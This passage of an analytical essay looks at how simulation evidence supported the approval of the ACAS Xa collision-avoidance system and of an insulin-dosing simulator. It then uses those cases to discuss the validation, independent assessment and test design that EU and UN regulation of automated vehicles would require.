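Other teams checked the system with different methods. In 2015, Ritchie Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing to find likely sequences of events that ended in a near collision. The same year, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues compared the table with formally proven safe regions and found situations where its advice was not provably safe. A low risk ratio did not rule out such cases, but the developers could examine them and decide whether to change the table.

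### Virtual patients for insulin dosing

People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin. Too little insulin damages the body over years, and too much can kill within hours. An automated system measures glucose every few minutes and adjusts an insulin pump. Developers normally had to test such a system on animals before testing it on people.

In January 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials, but not human trials, of certain insulin treatments. The simulator contained 300 virtual patients, divided equally among adults, adolescents and children. Each patient was a set of values for the same equations, which describe how food and insulin change blood glucose.

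The equations came from a study of 204 people without diabetes, in whom researchers had traced glucose from a meal through the body. To represent type 1 diabetes, the developers removed the body's own insulin, added insulin that enters under the skin, and adjusted the other parameters. The virtual patients were therefore partly extrapolated and had to be validated against real patients. In three comparisons described by Boris Kovatchev and colleagues in 2009, the simulator reproduced how much a unit of insulin lowers glucose across the population, the glucose traces of children in a clinical study, and the falls in glucose that researchers had deliberately induced in adults.

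The first human trials followed within months. Kovatchev and colleagues reported in 2010 on 20 adults who spent nights in hospital with and without a controller designed entirely in simulation. Automatic control reduced episodes of low glucose from 23 to 5 and raised the share of the night within the target range from 64% to 78%. These results support the decision to skip animal testing. They don't show that the simulator predicts rates of low glucose correctly, because 20 people are too few and the trial compared the results of two treatments with each other rather than with the simulator's predictions.

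Later data also led to a new version of the simulator, released in 2013, which improved the response to low glucose and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Roberto Visentin and colleagues compared this version with 96 glucose traces recorded after meals in 24 patients and reported a good match. Products still needed clinical evidence. Control-IQ, a commercial system that grew out of the Virginia research, went through a six-month trial with 168 people before the FDA cleared it in 2019. The share of time that glucose was in the target range rose from 61% to 71% in the group that used the system and stayed at 59% in the control group.

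### Why driving is harder

| | ACAS Xa | Virtual patients | Driving on open roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Mostly transponder replies from other aircraft | One glucose reading every few minutes | Anything that may appear in front of a camera |
| Possible actions | Climb, descend or level off | More or less insulin | Any combination of steering and braking |
| Others who react | Usually one other crew | None | Many drivers, cyclists and pedestrians |
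| What simulation had to show | Less risk than without the system, or with TCAS II | Enough safety to begin a supervised trial | A very low failure rate without supervision |
| Other protection | Air traffic control and two pilots | Medical staff | Often none |

The fourth row matters most. An error in how often aircraft meet cancels out in a risk ratio, because it changes the risk with and without the system by the same factor. An error in how often other vehicles cut in does not cancel out when an automated car has a limit on collisions per hour, because twice as many cut-ins mean twice as many collisions. A developer could use a ratio for cars too, by running a simulated human driver through the same cut-ins, but would then have to validate the model of the human driver.

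A wrong result also had milder consequences in both approvals. If the virtual patients had been inaccurate, a doctor at the bedside could have stopped the pump. If ACAS Xa gives no alert, the crew and the controller may still separate the aircraft. ACAS Xa is still the more useful precedent, because its record of collision avoidance was almost entirely simulated when it entered service.

### Is approval an experiment on the public?

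Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that European approval never resolves the uncertainties about automated vehicles. He says the EU regulation limits where they may drive, requires scenario tests and leaves much of the testing until the vehicles are in service, while both the technology and the rules continue to change. He argues that this makes members of the public subjects in an indefinite experiment.

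This is largely right as a description, and the 3/n rule explains why. Suppose the first 1,500 cars of a type each drive 4,000 hours a year. At the EU's indicative rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, they would cause 0.6 deaths a year. A year without a death would show only that the rate is below 5 × 10⁻⁷, and showing that it is below 10⁻⁷ would take five such years. An authority that approves any system therefore has to accept some uncertainty about rare deaths.

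A regulator can reply that capping the number of cars limits the harm. If the true rate were ten times the indicative figure, the 1,500 cars would cause about six deaths in the first year, whereas 150,000 would cause 600. The cap, predictions recorded in advance and agreed conditions for suspension also make the release far more controlled than an ordinary product launch. But limits and monitoring do not resolve the problem of consent. Unlike the 20 adults in the insulin trial, a pedestrian who crosses in front of an automated car has not volunteered.

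### Who checks the manufacturer?

A manufacturer that builds the vehicle, the simulator and the safety case can make the same mistake in all three, and has a reason not to look for it. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, supports safety cases in its comments on the draft global regulation. It warns, however, that they could become a "documentation exercise" without meaningful independent evaluation. It asks for independent assessment, measurable criteria for deciding whether a system matches a careful human driver, and crash reports that include the miles driven.

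In 2006 a fire aboard a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the hazard, largely because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe. The review also blamed the company hired as independent adviser. Outside assessors therefore need the time, data and incentive to find faults, because their signature alone is not enough.

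Manufacturers can fairly answer that nobody else has the design data and that an assessor would need years to build a second simulator. But the assessor can do without one by collecting its own track measurements, keeping them secret and asking the manufacturer to predict them, as in the twenty cut-ins above. These measurements are even more important because the EU regulation, though it provides for tests by the authority, bars the authority from substituting its own judgement of the simulation team's expertise for the manufacturer's.

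The objection is stronger in the United States because no authority reviews the safety case before the vehicle goes on sale. Consumer Reports suggests that NHTSA could direct evaluations itself or require independent experts to verify and validate the driving system.

### Fixed tests or a reviewed argument

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers and suppliers in the United States, supports the global regulation but objects to parts of it. It argues that nobody can yet measure the performance of a competent and careful human driver, and that the rules do not define when validation is sufficient. It calls the credibility requirements for simulation "extremely prescriptive" because some cover the qualifications of individual staff. It also doubts that third-party testers have the technical capacity to assess automated driving in complex situations, and argues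 that rules about internal processes fit poorly with self-certification.

The Alliance and Consumer Reports agree about the benchmark, and they are right, because the two driver models in the UN rules for lane keeping lead to different verdicts on the same 15-metre cut-in. The complaint about staff is weaker, because an untrained team can get false passes from an accurate simulator by using it outside its validation domain. Limited capacity among testers is a problem, but it is a reason to train assessors and choose tests carefully, not to do without them.

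A published list of tests with fixed thresholds would give manufacturers the certainty that the Alliance wants. The UN rules rely more on the safety case, the audit and monitoring than on such tests. The European Commission explains in its regulation that manufacturers have to supplement the tests with documentation because automated driving is so complex. It also wants pass and fail criteria that apply to all safety-relevant combinations of parameters, not only the tested ones. Industry associations welcomed the flexibility that a safety case leaves for innovation (GlobalAutoRegs).

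A manufacturer can also optimise for a fixed test. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars had detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test ran. Something similar could happen with an automated vehicle without deliberate fraud. If the official cut-in test always used a 20-metre gap, a developer who trained the software repeatedly on that test could improve the result without improving the vehicle's behaviour at 17 metres.

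The authority can avoid this by publishing the range of test conditions but not the exact values. It might announce that the tests will include cars and motorcycles, gaps of 10 to 30 metres and closing speeds of up to 10 metres per second, then draw the specific combinations on the day. Manufacturers would know what they have to achieve, and the only way to prepare would be to make the vehicle safe throughout the range.
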